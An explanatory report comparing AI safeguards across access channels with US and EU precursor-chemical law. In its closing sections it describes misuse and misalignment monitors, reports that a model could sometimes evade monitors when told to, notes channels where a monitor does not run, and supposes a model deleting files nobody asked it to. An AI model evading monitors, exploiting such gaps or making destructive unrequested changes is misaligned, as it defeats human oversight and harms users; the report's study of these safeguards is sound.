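# Setting safeguards for AI models by access channel, with lessons from the control of precursor chemicals

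## AI access channels and chemical precursor control: what is being compared

An access channel is the route by which a user reaches an AI model. A user might type a question into a phone app, use a shop's website that passes the question to a model run by another company, use a model at a bank that has negotiated its own contract, or download a model and run it at home. Safeguards are all the measures AI developers use to try to prevent misuse, from training a model to refuse some requests to closing an account. Companies and researchers disagree about whether safeguards should differ between channels.

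Drug law deals with an older version of this problem, because illegal drug makers need chemicals that ordinary industry also buys. Since the late 1980s, governments have let trade in these chemicals continue but placed duties on the businesses involved. Those duties depend on the substance and on how it reaches the buyer.

### Frontier models and four ways to reach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. No single test marks the boundary, but regulators have used training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a rough proxy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite the EU's AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. They consider compute a coarse measure because its relationship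 to capability changes as training methods become more efficient.

Developers' own safety frameworks rate models by tested ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, places Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

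*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Each step towards openness spreads power more widely but reduces control over risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples on a similar scale, including the image generator Midjourney v7 for hosted access, Claude 4 for API access, and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 for downloadable models. Four channels are enough for comparing safeguards.

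| Channel | How the user reaches the model | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer interface | Through the provider's own app or website | A tenant asks ChatGPT to draft a letter to the landlord |
| Developer API | Through another company's software, which sends requests to the model, often for users the provider never meets | A shopper asks a retailer's help window where a parcel is |
| Enterprise contract | Through an employer that has bought access on agreed terms | An insurer's staff summarise claims files |
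| Open weights | By downloading the model's parameters and running them on any suitable hardware | A clinic runs a model on its own machines so that patient records stay in the building |

The clinic's motive is common. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists reasons to use open weights, including the need to keep sensitive data on the premises and to work in places without a reliable connection. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. A developer can publish them and still withhold the training code and data, so an open-weight model is not necessarily "open source".

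The enterprise contract has no place of its own on either scale because it is more a legal arrangement than a technical one. An insurer's staff covered by such a contract may use the ordinary app, the API or a cloud company's platform. The contract still needs separate treatment because it can change what data the provider is allowed to keep. Some customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), a promise that the provider will not keep prompts and answers once it has processed a request.

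### The safeguards a request passes through

The first three channels are hosted, meaning the model runs on computers that the provider or a cloud partner operates, and safeguards can be applied at several points.

Account checks come before any request. The user signs up, accepts the terms, perhaps pays, and for some uses must prove who they are. Trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a less restricted model, depend on this step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, includes such restrictions among its measures because they reduce what a bad actor can try to reach.

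The request then reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain tasks. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse to help deploy malicious software or steal login details. It gave Astra a second, stricter setting, in which it refuses most "dual-use" security requests, meaning those with both lawful and harmful purposes. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary of this kind to accounts it rates as higher risk, so the model's answers depend partly on the account's rating.

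Users can sometimes defeat refusal training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round it. Providers therefore add classifiers, separate models that label requests, answers or the main model's internal activity as harmful or harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes two for cybersecurity. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about where the answer falls in a list of threat types, and blocks the answer if the risk is high. Running the fast classifier first presumably saves computation, because the second model doesn't have to check unrelated content. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers, hoping that a trick that defeats one will not defeat the other.

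Monitoring over time is meant to detect misuse that no single request reveals. A user can split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI includes this pattern in its threat model for Astra. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy for its most capable Claude models, is likewise based on the reasoning that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests, so the safeguards need a stored window of usage. Because this layer depends on records, it is in direct tension with promises of zero data retention.

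As a last step, OpenAI acts on the account. Depending on the case, it may monitor the account more closely, move it to a configuration that blocks more, invite the user to apply for trusted access, cut off the most advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account. An API customer may have thousands of users behind one account, so OpenAI lets such customers attach a safety identifier to each request, which allows it to act against one end user and leave the customer's product running. The company concedes that acting on whole accounts is imprecise in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers do similar things.

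Even within one company, these layers work differently across products. OpenAI states that its enforcement thresholds "vary by product surface". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a small example involving a monitor for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

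Open-weight models lack most of the safeguard stack. Refusal training is included in the downloaded file, but anyone with the file can alter it. Toh and Jain point out that the developer can no longer monitor that copy, limit its use, update its safeguards or revoke access to it.

### Precursors and diversion

A precursor is a chemical used to make an illegal drug. Most precursors also have lawful uses. Acetone is a common solvent, and pseudoephedrine is an ingredient of cold medicines. Diversion is the movement of a lawful product into unlawful use. It can begin with theft or with an ordinary sale to a buyer who lies about the purpose. The AI equivalent is the use of permitted access for a forbidden purpose or by someone the provider never approved.

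Banning precursors would mostly affect people who use them lawfully. In its history *U.S. Chemical Control*, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) explains that chemicals face much lighter controls than drugs because most have legitimate industrial applications. It calls the chemicals "regulated" rather than "controlled", the word it uses for drugs. The DEA's chemical programme aims both to deny precursors to traffickers and to ensure that lawful markets have enough of them, and these aims conflict. The law therefore leaves the trade open but requires traders to identify themselves, keep records and report anything suspicious.

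Two legal texts from 1988 established this approach. One was a convention against drug trafficking, which delegates from 106 states adopted in Vienna on 19 December. In the preamble, the states attributed a rise in clandestine drug manufacture to the "ready availability" of precursors, other chemicals and solvents (United Nations, 1988). Article 12 requires each state to take the measures it considers appropriate to prevent the diversion of substances listed in the annexed Tables I and II. States may license the makers and distributors of these substances, and may stop them from stockpiling more than normal business needs. States must also monitor international trade in the substances in close cooperation with manufacturers, importers, exporters, wholesalers and retailers, who must inform the authorities of suspicious orders.

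Article 12 also governs how a substance gets onto the lists. The International Narcotics Control Board, the treaty system's expert body, must consider how extensive, important and diverse the substance's lawful uses are, and how easily lawful users and illegal drug makers could switch to something else. The drafters thus anticipated displacement, the movement of misuse from a tightly controlled product or channel to a looser one.

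The American law, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988, took effect on 1 August 1989. According to DEA's *List I and List II Chemicals*, it was meant to tackle diversion "without interrupting access to chemicals destined for legitimate commerce". At first it covered 12 "precursor" chemicals, eight "essential" chemicals, and machines for pressing tablets and filling capsules. Businesses had to keep records of transactions and report imports and exports. A 1993 law renamed the two groups List I, which is more strictly controlled, and List II. DEA later counted 47 chemicals across the two lists.

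The Vienna conference adopted the convention, including Article 12, more than seven months before the Act came into force. In DEA's history, however, Article 12 came about after the Act had taken effect and traffickers had found suppliers outside the United States. Given the dates, it is safer to treat the Act and Article 12 as parallel developments, with American officials pressing for both.

### Three positions on AI safeguards

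Some people think a model should have the same safeguards on every access channel, since a dangerous ability is equally dangerous however users reach it. Anthropic comes close to this with its Covered Models, keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days in its own apps, in its API and on other companies' clouds. But it lets some eligible business customers use several of these models with zero data retention for a limited time, while its real-time classifiers still cover all traffic.

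Others hold that safeguards should depend on the access channel, because a provider sees and controls different things in each. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT on 23 April 2026, it held the model back from the API, writing in *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) that "API deployments require different safeguards". OpenAI released the model in the API one day later and updated the system card to describe the additional measures.

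A third view is that safeguards should depend on the user's verified identity. Toh and Jain would let anyone use less capable models anonymously, require registration and identity checks as capability rises, and reserve frontier systems for vetted organisations and purposes. Regulators would run the scheme. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) extends the idea to model weights. It suggests that only credentialed researchers should be able to download the weights of some high-risk models, much as the UK Biobank handles health data.

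Companies mix these approaches. OpenAI gives verified security workers a less restricted GPT-5.5, and Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners. The dispute is also partly about what "equal" means. Banning an account removes one person from a consumer app, but banning an API account could cut off every customer of an innocent business. Equal protection in all channels may therefore require different measures in each, and anyone who wants it would then need a way to show that the protection is equal.

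### Why chemicals, and where the comparison may fail

Precursor control is one of several possible comparisons. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the governance of AI use with banks' monitoring of transactions, the tracking of medicines' side effects after sale, and safety reporting in aviation. Banking is a good parallel for continuous monitoring, but chemicals are closer in another respect, because a precursor, like a model's answer, is an input with many innocent uses, and whoever obtains it still has to do further work before any harm results.

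Chemicals also pass through many businesses. The Act did not at first require these businesses to register, so DEA had to use questionnaires to find them. By December 1990 it had identified 2,859 handlers subject to the law, according to *Drug Control* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. An AI provider that sells through software companies and cloud platforms has similar trouble knowing who the end users are. Chemical controls have been in force since 1989, long enough for several rounds of new rules and responses from traffickers.

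Precursor chemicals and AI models differ in serious ways. A drum of solvent can be weighed, used up or seized by police, whereas a model file can be copied without limit. In hosted channels, however, AI is easier to monitor than chemicals. A chemical supplier sees an order but rarely what happens after delivery, while an AI provider can observe the use itself, provided it keeps the records. AI can also change faster than chemical controls take effect. A decision to list a chemical under Article 12 takes full effect 180 days after states receive notice of it. OpenAI released Astra, its first "Critical" model, 133 days after GPT-5.5, which it rated "High" for cybersecurity.

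## How chemical law sorts substances and sales channels

Under American chemical law, the substance and the amount determine whether a sale is covered, and the seller's place in the supply chain determines its duties. An importer, a wholesaler, a website and a corner shop can all sell the same chemical under quite different rules. EU law has a similar structure but uses its own lists.

### List I and List II

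In August 2026, List I had 42 entries and List II had 11, according to *§ 1310.02 Substances covered* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The total is 53, so the DEA's count of 47 is out of date.

List I includes only chemicals that are "important to the manufacture" of a drug, according to DEA's *Chemical Handler's Manual* (2022). DEA staff have a rule of thumb for telling the lists apart, which Howery gives in the DEA presentation *Chemical Registration Investigations*: List I chemicals become part of the finished drug, while List II chemicals are usually solvents and reagents used in everyday products.

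The main practical difference between List I and List II chemicals is registration. Anyone who makes, distributes, imports or exports a List I chemical must normally register with DEA and renew every year. A company that works from two sites needs two registrations, and so does a company that both imports and exports. DEA inspects new applicants before it approves them. A business that handles only List II chemicals does not have to register, but it must still keep records and report suspicious orders.

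eCFR's *Part 1310—Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines* requires each record to include the names, addresses and contact details of both parties, the date, the chemical and quantity, the method of transfer, and the type of identification the buyer showed. Normal business records are enough if they contain these details and staff can retrieve them easily. The business must keep them for two years, and DEA may inspect and copy them.

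### Thresholds and exempt mixtures

These duties apply to "regulated transactions". For many chemicals, a sale counts as one only when it reaches a set quantity. eCFR's *§ 1310.04 Maintenance of records* gives thresholds for 20 of the 42 List I entries, from 1 gram of propionic anhydride to 40 kilograms of N-acetylanthranilic acid. The other 22 have no threshold, so the duties apply to sales of any size. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are among these 22, although retail sales of medicines containing them come under separate rules.

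List II thresholds are mostly much higher than those for List I. The rules cover domestic sales of acetone from 50 gallons, acetic anhydride from 250 gallons, and potassium permanganate from 55 kilograms.

Customers could easily avoid a threshold on single sales, so the regulations usually set it on a customer's total purchases in a calendar month. A company with several branches must also have a system for detecting customers who stay under the threshold by buying from more than one branch. AI providers face a similar problem when a user spreads a harmful project over several accounts.

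DEA exempts mixtures in which the concentration of a listed chemical is low enough. The limits in eCFR's *§ 1310.12 Exempt chemical mixtures* include 20 per cent for acetic anhydride and 15 per cent for potassium permanganate. Finished paints and coatings are exempt as a category, but mixtures that contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine get no exemption for low concentration. If a mixture isn't exempt under these rules, its manufacturer can apply for an individual exemption. DEA may grant one if the mixture is hard to use for making drugs and the listed chemical can't be readily recovered from it. DEA can withdraw an exemption if it finds evidence of diversion, and people who knowingly misuse an exempt mixture can still face prosecution.

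### Why solvents have lighter rules

The rules are especially light for the solvents acetone, toluene and 2-butanone. Their domestic sales are exempt from the monthly adding-up, and the 35 per cent concentration limit for mixtures, which counts these and two other solvents together, applies only to exports. Importers send DEA quarterly reports instead of notifying it of shipments in advance.

This is partly because acetone is in so many workshops and shops that registering and inspecting every seller would take an enormous effort, nearly all of it spent on lawful trade. Controlling solvents would also bring less benefit, because a drug maker who cannot get one solvent can often use another, whereas a chemical that becomes part of the drug is usually harder to replace. Article 12 of the 1988 convention reflects both points.

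Exports are an exception because chemicals shipped abroad were being diverted to make cocaine. According to DEA's manual, American firms in the 1980s were exporting large quantities of acetone, 2-butanone and potassium permanganate to cocaine-producing countries, where much of it reached illegal laboratories. The rules for solvents are still tighter for exports in several respects.

### The EU's categories

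The EU regulates trade in drug precursors within the Union under Regulation 273/2004 and trade with other countries under Regulation 111/2005. Both impose strict conditions on named substances (Bąkowski, 2026, *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*).

Regulation 273/2004 divides its listed substances into three categories:

- Category 1 includes ephedrine and other substances close to the finished drug. A business needs a licence to possess or sell them, and may supply them only to other licence holders.
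- Category 2 includes acetic anhydride and potassium permanganate. Sellers must register, although small yearly quantities are exempt.
- Category 3 covers common solvents and acids, which businesses may trade inside the EU without a licence or registration.

Regulation 111/2005 uses the same categories for imports and exports. It adds a fourth category for medicines that contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, because the rules for trade within the Union do not cover finished medicines.

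The European scheme resembles the American one, but the two sometimes differ. Acetic anhydride is on List II in the United States, so an American dealer can sell it without registering, while a European dealer must register to sell more than small amounts. The chemical is the same in both places, so the difference must come from how each government weighs the risk of diversion against the burden on lawful trade.

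### Changes in 2025 and 2026

DEA published amendments to its lists on 2 October 2025 and 3 April 2026. The April amendment put P2P methyl glycidic acid on List I from 4 May. DEA's *Designation of P2P Methyl Glycidic Acid as a List I Chemical* (2026) states that the chemical has no legitimate use and that illegal laboratories had adopted it to get round controls on another substance. Because there was no lawful trade to protect, DEA set no threshold and no exempt concentration.

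Even so, the American listing was slow. It took effect more than two years after the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs added the chemical to the convention's Table I on 19 March 2024. Other changes are still pending. DEA's log of regulatory actions (2026) shows a July proposal to put phenethyl halides on List I and an August proposal to amend an existing entry, but no final rule on either by early December.

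In Europe, controls on nine more precursors took effect on 18 September 2026, after the first EU-level assessments by the Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026). A European Commission proposal dated 3 December 2025 would also replace both regulations with a single one, and it was still before the European Parliament in June 2026. One aim, according to the Commission's *Commission cracks down chemical supply behind illegal drugs production*, is to act faster against "designer precursors", which criminal groups use because existing controls do not cover them. These chemicals have no known lawful use outside research and innovation.

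Any system that names substances one at a time has this weakness, because officials must notice a new chemical and then complete the procedure for listing it. An AI provider that blocks named topics could have the same problem, though it can change a classifier without a public rulemaking.

### Importers, exporters, brokers and distributors

Once a chemical is on a list and the amount is large enough, the seller's remaining duties depend on its role. International trade has the strictest timetable. eCFR's *§ 1313.12 Notification prior to import* requires importers to notify DEA, normally 15 calendar days in advance. Importers may not bring the chemical in until DEA has issued a transaction number, according to the copy of the rules on Lexaris, a legal database. Exporters face the same 15-day period.

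The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows a waiver of the notice period when a regular importer intends to supply a regular customer, and the current rules keep a similar waiver. DEA's manual defines a regular importer as one that has imported the chemical at least once in the past six months or twice in the past year, and has reported this to DEA. The version of the rules on CustomsMobile, a site for customs users, shows that the waiver for acetone, toluene and 2-butanone depends only on the chemical, not on trading history.

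Under eCFR's *§ 1313.32 Notification of international transactions*, a broker in the United States who arranges a sale of a regulated chemical between two other countries must notify DEA at least 15 calendar days beforehand if the amount reaches the chemical's threshold, or for any amount if the chemical has no threshold. This applies even if the broker never handles the chemical and it never enters American territory.

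By contrast, the trucking company that carries a drum of chemicals in the normal course of business has no such duty. A warehouse can also store List I chemicals for a registered company without registering itself, provided it returns them only to the company and site they came from. If it ships them to anyone else, it becomes a distributor and must register. The duties depend mostly on control over who receives the chemical, and less on physical possession. AI has comparable intermediaries. Some companies only run a model on their servers, while others also choose who may use it.

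A domestic distributor does not have to notify DEA before ordinary sales, and there is no general cap on how much it may sell. It must identify the customer, keep a record of the sale and report anything suspicious. The customer may have no duties. For example, a furniture factory that buys acetone only for its own use is not a regulated person.

### Retail and mail-order sales under the 2005 Act

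Shops were once a fairly open channel. In the 1990s, as DEA tightened control of bulk chemicals, illegal drug makers turned to over-the-counter cold and allergy medicines. Congress responded in 2000 by lowering the threshold for retail sales of pseudoephedrine from 24 to nine grams per transaction. It went much further with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law on 9 March 2006. The Act covers non-prescription medicines that contain ephedrine, pseudoephedrine or phenylpropanolamine. Its limits on sales took effect that April and its rules for shop counters in September, according to DEA's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006).

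The eCFR's *Part 1314—Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* sets out the rules as of June 2026. A shop must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and staff must hand it directly to the buyer. Tablets and capsules must come in blister packs with no more than two doses per blister, or in single-dose packets where blisters are not feasible. The buyer must show state or federal photo identification or another accepted document.

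The shop also keeps a logbook. Each entry gives the product, the quantity, the buyer's name and address, and the date and time. The buyer signs, and the seller checks the name against the buyer's identification. A notice warns buyers that a false entry can lead to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. The shop keeps each entry for at least two years. A single package with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine needs no entry, so a traveller can buy two ordinary tablets without signing.

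The logbook holds personal information about people with colds, so the rules restrict its use. The shop discloses entries to DEA and to state and local police as appropriate. Otherwise, it may use them only to comply with the law or to help with a product recall.

Instead of registering with DEA, a shop trains its staff and then certifies, once a year for each location, that it has done so and understands the rules. Certification costs $21 but is free for pharmacies already registered to dispense controlled drugs. The Act provided for a website that would accept certifications automatically, without any contact with officials. These requirements are much easier to meet than the inspection that a List I wholesaler must pass. If a shop breaks the sales rules, DEA can take steps to bar it from selling these products, and can suspend sales at once if it finds an imminent danger to public health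 or safety.

Mail-order sellers have to check identity without seeing the buyer. Before shipping, they must obtain a copy of the buyer's photo identification and match the name and address to the order. If the parcel is going to somebody else, they must verify that person too, and they may not ship if they cannot. They also report their sales to the DEA each month, whereas a shop keeps a logbook and produces it on request. Since another Act in 2010, mail-order sellers have had to train staff and certify themselves, as shops do.

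The gram limits vary with the type of seller, and one of them applies to the buyer:

| Who must obey the limit | In one day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Shop at a fixed address | 3.6 g to any one buyer | No separate limit |
| Mobile vendor, such as a market stall | 3.6 g to any one buyer | 7.5 g to any one buyer |
| Mail-order seller | 3.6 g to any one buyer | 7.5 g to any one buyer |
| Buyer | No separate limit | 9 g from all retail sellers together |

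These figures refer to the "base", the active chemical without the salt that manufacturers combine it with. The DEA equates 3.6 grams of base with 146 common 30-milligram pseudoephedrine hydrochloride tablets, 7.5 grams with 305 and 9 grams with 366.

The nine-gram limit comes from the criminal statute on possession, not the rules for sellers, and a buyer who knowingly or intentionally exceeds it commits an offence. Under the 2009 text of the statute, reproduced by Syracuse University's research centre TRAC as *Sec. 844. Penalties for simple possession*, a first offence can bring up to a year in prison, a fine of at least $1,000, or both. The buyer may import no more than 7.5 of the nine grams by post or private carrier.

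### One product and four buyers

All of these rules can apply to the same tablet. Suppose a packaging factory, a pharmacy chain, a mail-order customer and a shopper all buy 30-milligram pseudoephedrine tablets, and each finished box holds 24. The factory buys half a million loose tablets, containing about 12 kilograms of the base chemical, to put into blister packs. The chain then orders 10,000 boxes from a wholesaler for its shops.

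| Buyer | Limit on the purchase | What the seller must do | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging factory | No cap on a single sale, but an annual quota for the factory | Register with DEA, identify the factory, record the sale, report it if suspicious | Register as a manufacturer, obtain a quota, keep records |
| Pharmacy chain | No gram cap | The same, and supply only shops that have certified themselves | Train staff and certify each shop every year |
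| Mail-order customer | 6 boxes in a day and 12 in 30 days from the same seller | Certify itself, check a copy of the customer's identification before shipping, report the sale to DEA | Supply identification and stay within the nine-gram limit |
| Shopper | 6 boxes in a day from the same shop, and 15 in 30 days from all sellers | Certify itself, keep the tablets out of reach, check identification, fill in the logbook | Show identification, sign the logbook and stay within the nine-gram limit |

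The factory counts as a manufacturer because the law defines manufacturing to include packaging. It would not need a separate chemical registration if DEA had already registered it to do the same work with controlled drugs. A wholesaler could qualify for a similar exemption.

If the shopper asks for a seventh box on the same day, the pharmacist has to refuse, even though the factory has just bought more than 3,000 times the shopper's daily limit in a single order. DEA has inspected the factory, knows who runs it and can return to examine its books, and the factory has a valuable registration to lose. The pharmacist has only an identity card and a signature and can't track the tablets after the sale, so a small cap limits how much the pharmacist can hand over by mistake.

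### How far the seller's knowledge explains the rules

How strict the rules are depends on the substance, the quantity and what the seller can know about the buyer. When the seller knows little, a fixed cap can make up for some of the missing knowledge. The nine-gram limit fits this account. A shop's logbook does not show what a customer bought at other shops, so the shop could not reliably enforce a limit covering every seller, and Congress placed that limit on the buyer. The waiver for regular importers also fits, because a record of past trade makes advance notice less useful.

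Other rules are harder to explain by what the seller knows about the buyer. A shop could use its logbook to add up a customer's purchases over 30 days, as a mail-order seller can with its shipping records, but only the mail-order seller has a 30-day cap. An exporter of acetone usually knows less about a foreign customer than a domestic distributor knows about a local one, yet the export threshold is 500 gallons, ten times the domestic threshold. Anyone can buy a small tin of acetone without showing identification, so the tight limits on shoppers depend first on the substance.

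Much of this unevenness arose because Congress wrote the rules in stages between 1988 and 2010, often after traffickers had moved to a product or seller that the existing law did not cover. Congress required shops to certify themselves before it required the same of mail-order sellers, who never meet their customers. The principle describes the resulting law fairly well, but nobody seems to have designed the whole system around it.

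Quantity limits are the hardest part of chemical law to apply to AI. Someone making illegal drugs needs a certain weight of a precursor, and one box of tablets contains too little to matter much. But in some fields, a single answer from a model might be enough to cause harm. In other cases, such as a long hacking project, the harm builds up over many requests, so it makes more sense to add up usage, as chemical sellers add up monthly purchases.

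Giving known customers more freedom is easier to apply to AI, and trusted access programmes already do it. But a registered chemical company accepts inspections and keeps records in return for the right to buy in bulk. If an AI company gave a large customer both a less restricted model and zero data retention, the customer would get the extra freedom without the records that justify it in chemical law, unless it kept those records itself and let someone check them.

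## What an AI provider can see and stop in each channel

Chemical law gives more freedom to buyers whom the seller or the DEA knows well. Applying this idea to AI means working out what a provider can learn about its users in each channel and what it can do when something looks wrong. Much of this depends on the channel, but some depends on technical choices that users never see, such as which API a developer has built on.

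### The four channels compared

Products and contracts differ, so the table describes a typical large provider.

| Question | Consumer interface | Developer API | Enterprise contract | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can the provider identify? | The account holder | The customer, and its end users only through tags the customer supplies | The organisation, and staff with their own workspace accounts | Normally nobody after the download |
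| What content does it see? | Prompts, answers, and the model's reasoning and actions | The same, plus the developer's instructions to the model | The same as in the app or API that staff use | None |
| How long does it keep content? | As long as its consumer terms allow | Often 30 days, unless it has agreed to ZDR | As the contract provides, from zero upwards | It has nothing to keep |
| Can it link requests? | Yes, within an account | Only if the interface or the customer preserves the link | Yes, within a workspace, but less so under ZDR | No |
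| Can it interrupt? | It can block an answer or pause a task, which the user may be able to resume | It can block an answer and, on some interfaces, stop a task for good | As in the app or API, but a stopped task may not resume under ZDR | No |
| Can it ban or withdraw? | It can restrict or close the account | It can cut off one end user or the whole customer | It can cut off a user or the organisation | No, because existing copies keep working |

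An account in a consumer app usually belongs to one person, so the provider can track that person's behaviour over time. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on cases of self-harm and violence in which the user's intent isn't clear from any single message. It also applies stricter rules to users it knows, or predicts, to be under 18. The provider still can't be sure who is typing, and a person can open more than one account.

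In the developer API, users reach the model through a product built by another company, the developer. The developer usually sends a system prompt with each request, which is a set of standing instructions, such as "help shoppers track their parcels", that the end user doesn't normally see. The provider receives the system prompt along with the user's words, so it has some evidence of what the product is for. But the developer wrote the system prompt, and if it describes the users as hospital staff, the provider can't tell from the text whether any of them works in a hospital.

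System prompts can also change how a safeguard works. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to ask for confirmation before certain actions when it operates a computer. API developers can write their own policy on when it should ask, so two products built on the same model may ask at different points. OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions still applies.

Enterprise users are easier to identify than the users of an API product, because the employer knows its staff and can investigate them. But if the enterprise has zero data retention (ZDR), the provider can check requests as they arrive but can't review them later. OpenAI makes up for this by blocking individual suspicious requests from organisations with ZDR, in addition to its usual limits on accounts, according to *Cybersecurity checks*, its guide for API customers.

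Stored conversations help a provider detect misuse that takes a long time. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic assumed that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company also ran more powerful classifiers on stored conversations, since these can take longer and use more computing power than classifiers that must keep up with a live chat. A provider that deletes everything immediately loses the user's history and can't run these stronger classifiers on it.

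Providers usually keep records for a fairly short time. OpenAI's Responses API, which many developers use to build agents, stores answers for 30 days by default, according to *Supervised fine-tuning*. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models dates from 9 June 2026, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If a project lasts several months, its early records could be deleted before it ends, unless the provider had already flagged the project.

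### Fine-tuning access

Some API customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, usually to give it a particular style or skill. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's refusals. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described experiments in which fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples removed many of the guardrails in two models for very little money.

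A provider that hosts fine-tuning can still inspect the result. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model from deployment if too many examples fail in any one category. None of the 13 is specifically about cybersecurity or biology, although the category for illegal acts could partly cover them. On its Azure cloud platform, Microsoft screens the training data for harmful content, then simulates conversations with the tuned model before the customer can use it.

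OpenAI is closing access to self-serve fine-tuning. Its supervised fine-tuning supports only three models from the older GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

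### How OpenAI monitors Astra for misuse

OpenAI runs two monitoring systems on GPT-6 Astra. The misuse monitor checks for users seeking harmful help. The misalignment monitor checks for the model going beyond what the user asked for, so an innocent user could trigger it.

The misuse monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in all conversations. Like GPT-5.5's monitor, it has two tiers. The first uses fast classifiers, for which OpenAI has updated those from GPT-5.5 and added newer ones that examine the model's internal activity. If any classifier flags content, that content goes to the second tier, a model that reasons about the answer and can block it. A student's question about vaccines might well reach the second tier, which would presumably let the answer through.

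The monitor also blocks some help that has lawful uses. In cybersecurity, for example, users outside the trusted access programme can't use Astra to search for software flaws on a large scale or to chain exploits.

OpenAI reserves a further check, activation classifiers, for higher-risk uses. These classifiers monitor activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer, for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. When a classifier finds such a pattern, the system pauses the text appearing on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content. If the content is harmful, the answer ends there. Otherwise the text resumes, so a false alarm only delays the answer. OpenAI first used this system with two GPT-5.6 models, and must train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ.

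This kind of check suits every hosted channel. It works while the model is running, so it doesn't need a stored history, and the provider doesn't have to know who the user is.

OpenAI tested the misuse monitor on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, some from real traffic and some artificial. The reasoning model in the second tier did about as well for Astra as it had for GPT-5.5. Astra is the more dangerous of the two models, so a monitor of the same quality leaves more risk for the other safeguards to reduce.

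One of those is refusal training, which has improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models.

For higher-risk accounts, OpenAI can switch on Astra's stricter refusal boundary, which has a counterpart for biology. It also gives its monitors more context for these users, which should help them detect a project split into small pieces.

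All of this relies on the account's rating, which in ChatGPT normally describes one person. An API account may carry the traffic of thousands of people, so a single setting for the whole account would either restrict all of them because of a few or leave those few unrestricted.

### Monitoring the model's own conduct

The misalignment monitor reads Astra's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before and between actions), its actions, and the rest of the conversation. It looks for signs of problems such as the model moving sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes nobody requested. It runs alongside the task and doesn't approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

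What happens after an alarm varies a good deal between products. Suppose someone asks Astra to tidy a shared folder, and it starts deleting contracts they never mentioned.

- **ChatGPT or Codex on a computer:** the task may pause. The user can read an explanation, compare Astra's actions with what they wanted, and may be able to let it continue. The monitor stays on if they do.
- **A phone, or a customer with ZDR:** the conversation may end without a detailed explanation, and the user can't resume it.
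- **The Responses API, with a connected conversation:** OpenAI blocks further steps and the developer's software receives an error. The developer generally can't resume that conversation.
- **The Responses API, with stateless requests:** the developer can receive an alert, but the system doesn't stop the task automatically.
- **The Chat Completions API:** this monitor doesn't run at all.

The details for apps come from OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, and those for the APIs come from its *Misalignment monitoring*. They show that a ChatGPT user on a phone may have no more chance to resume than an API customer, so a simple division between apps and the API would be slightly wrong.

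A stateless request has no lasting label linking it to other requests in the same conversation, though the developer's software may resend the earlier messages each time. OpenAI can examine each request but can't join them into what it calls a trajectory, the full sequence of the model's reasoning and actions. It also has no continuing conversation to pause. Developers can avoid these limits by keeping the model's reasoning between calls, holding a connection open, or using OpenAI's method for compressing long conversations.

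OpenAI excludes the Chat Completions API from this monitor because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. That limit removes much of what the monitor would read, and perhaps much of the risk. But OpenAI's explanation seems to allow for Astra using tools there without reasoning. The monitor would miss those actions, although the card's introduction describes it as covering all tool use by customers. The separate misuse monitor still covers Chat Completions.

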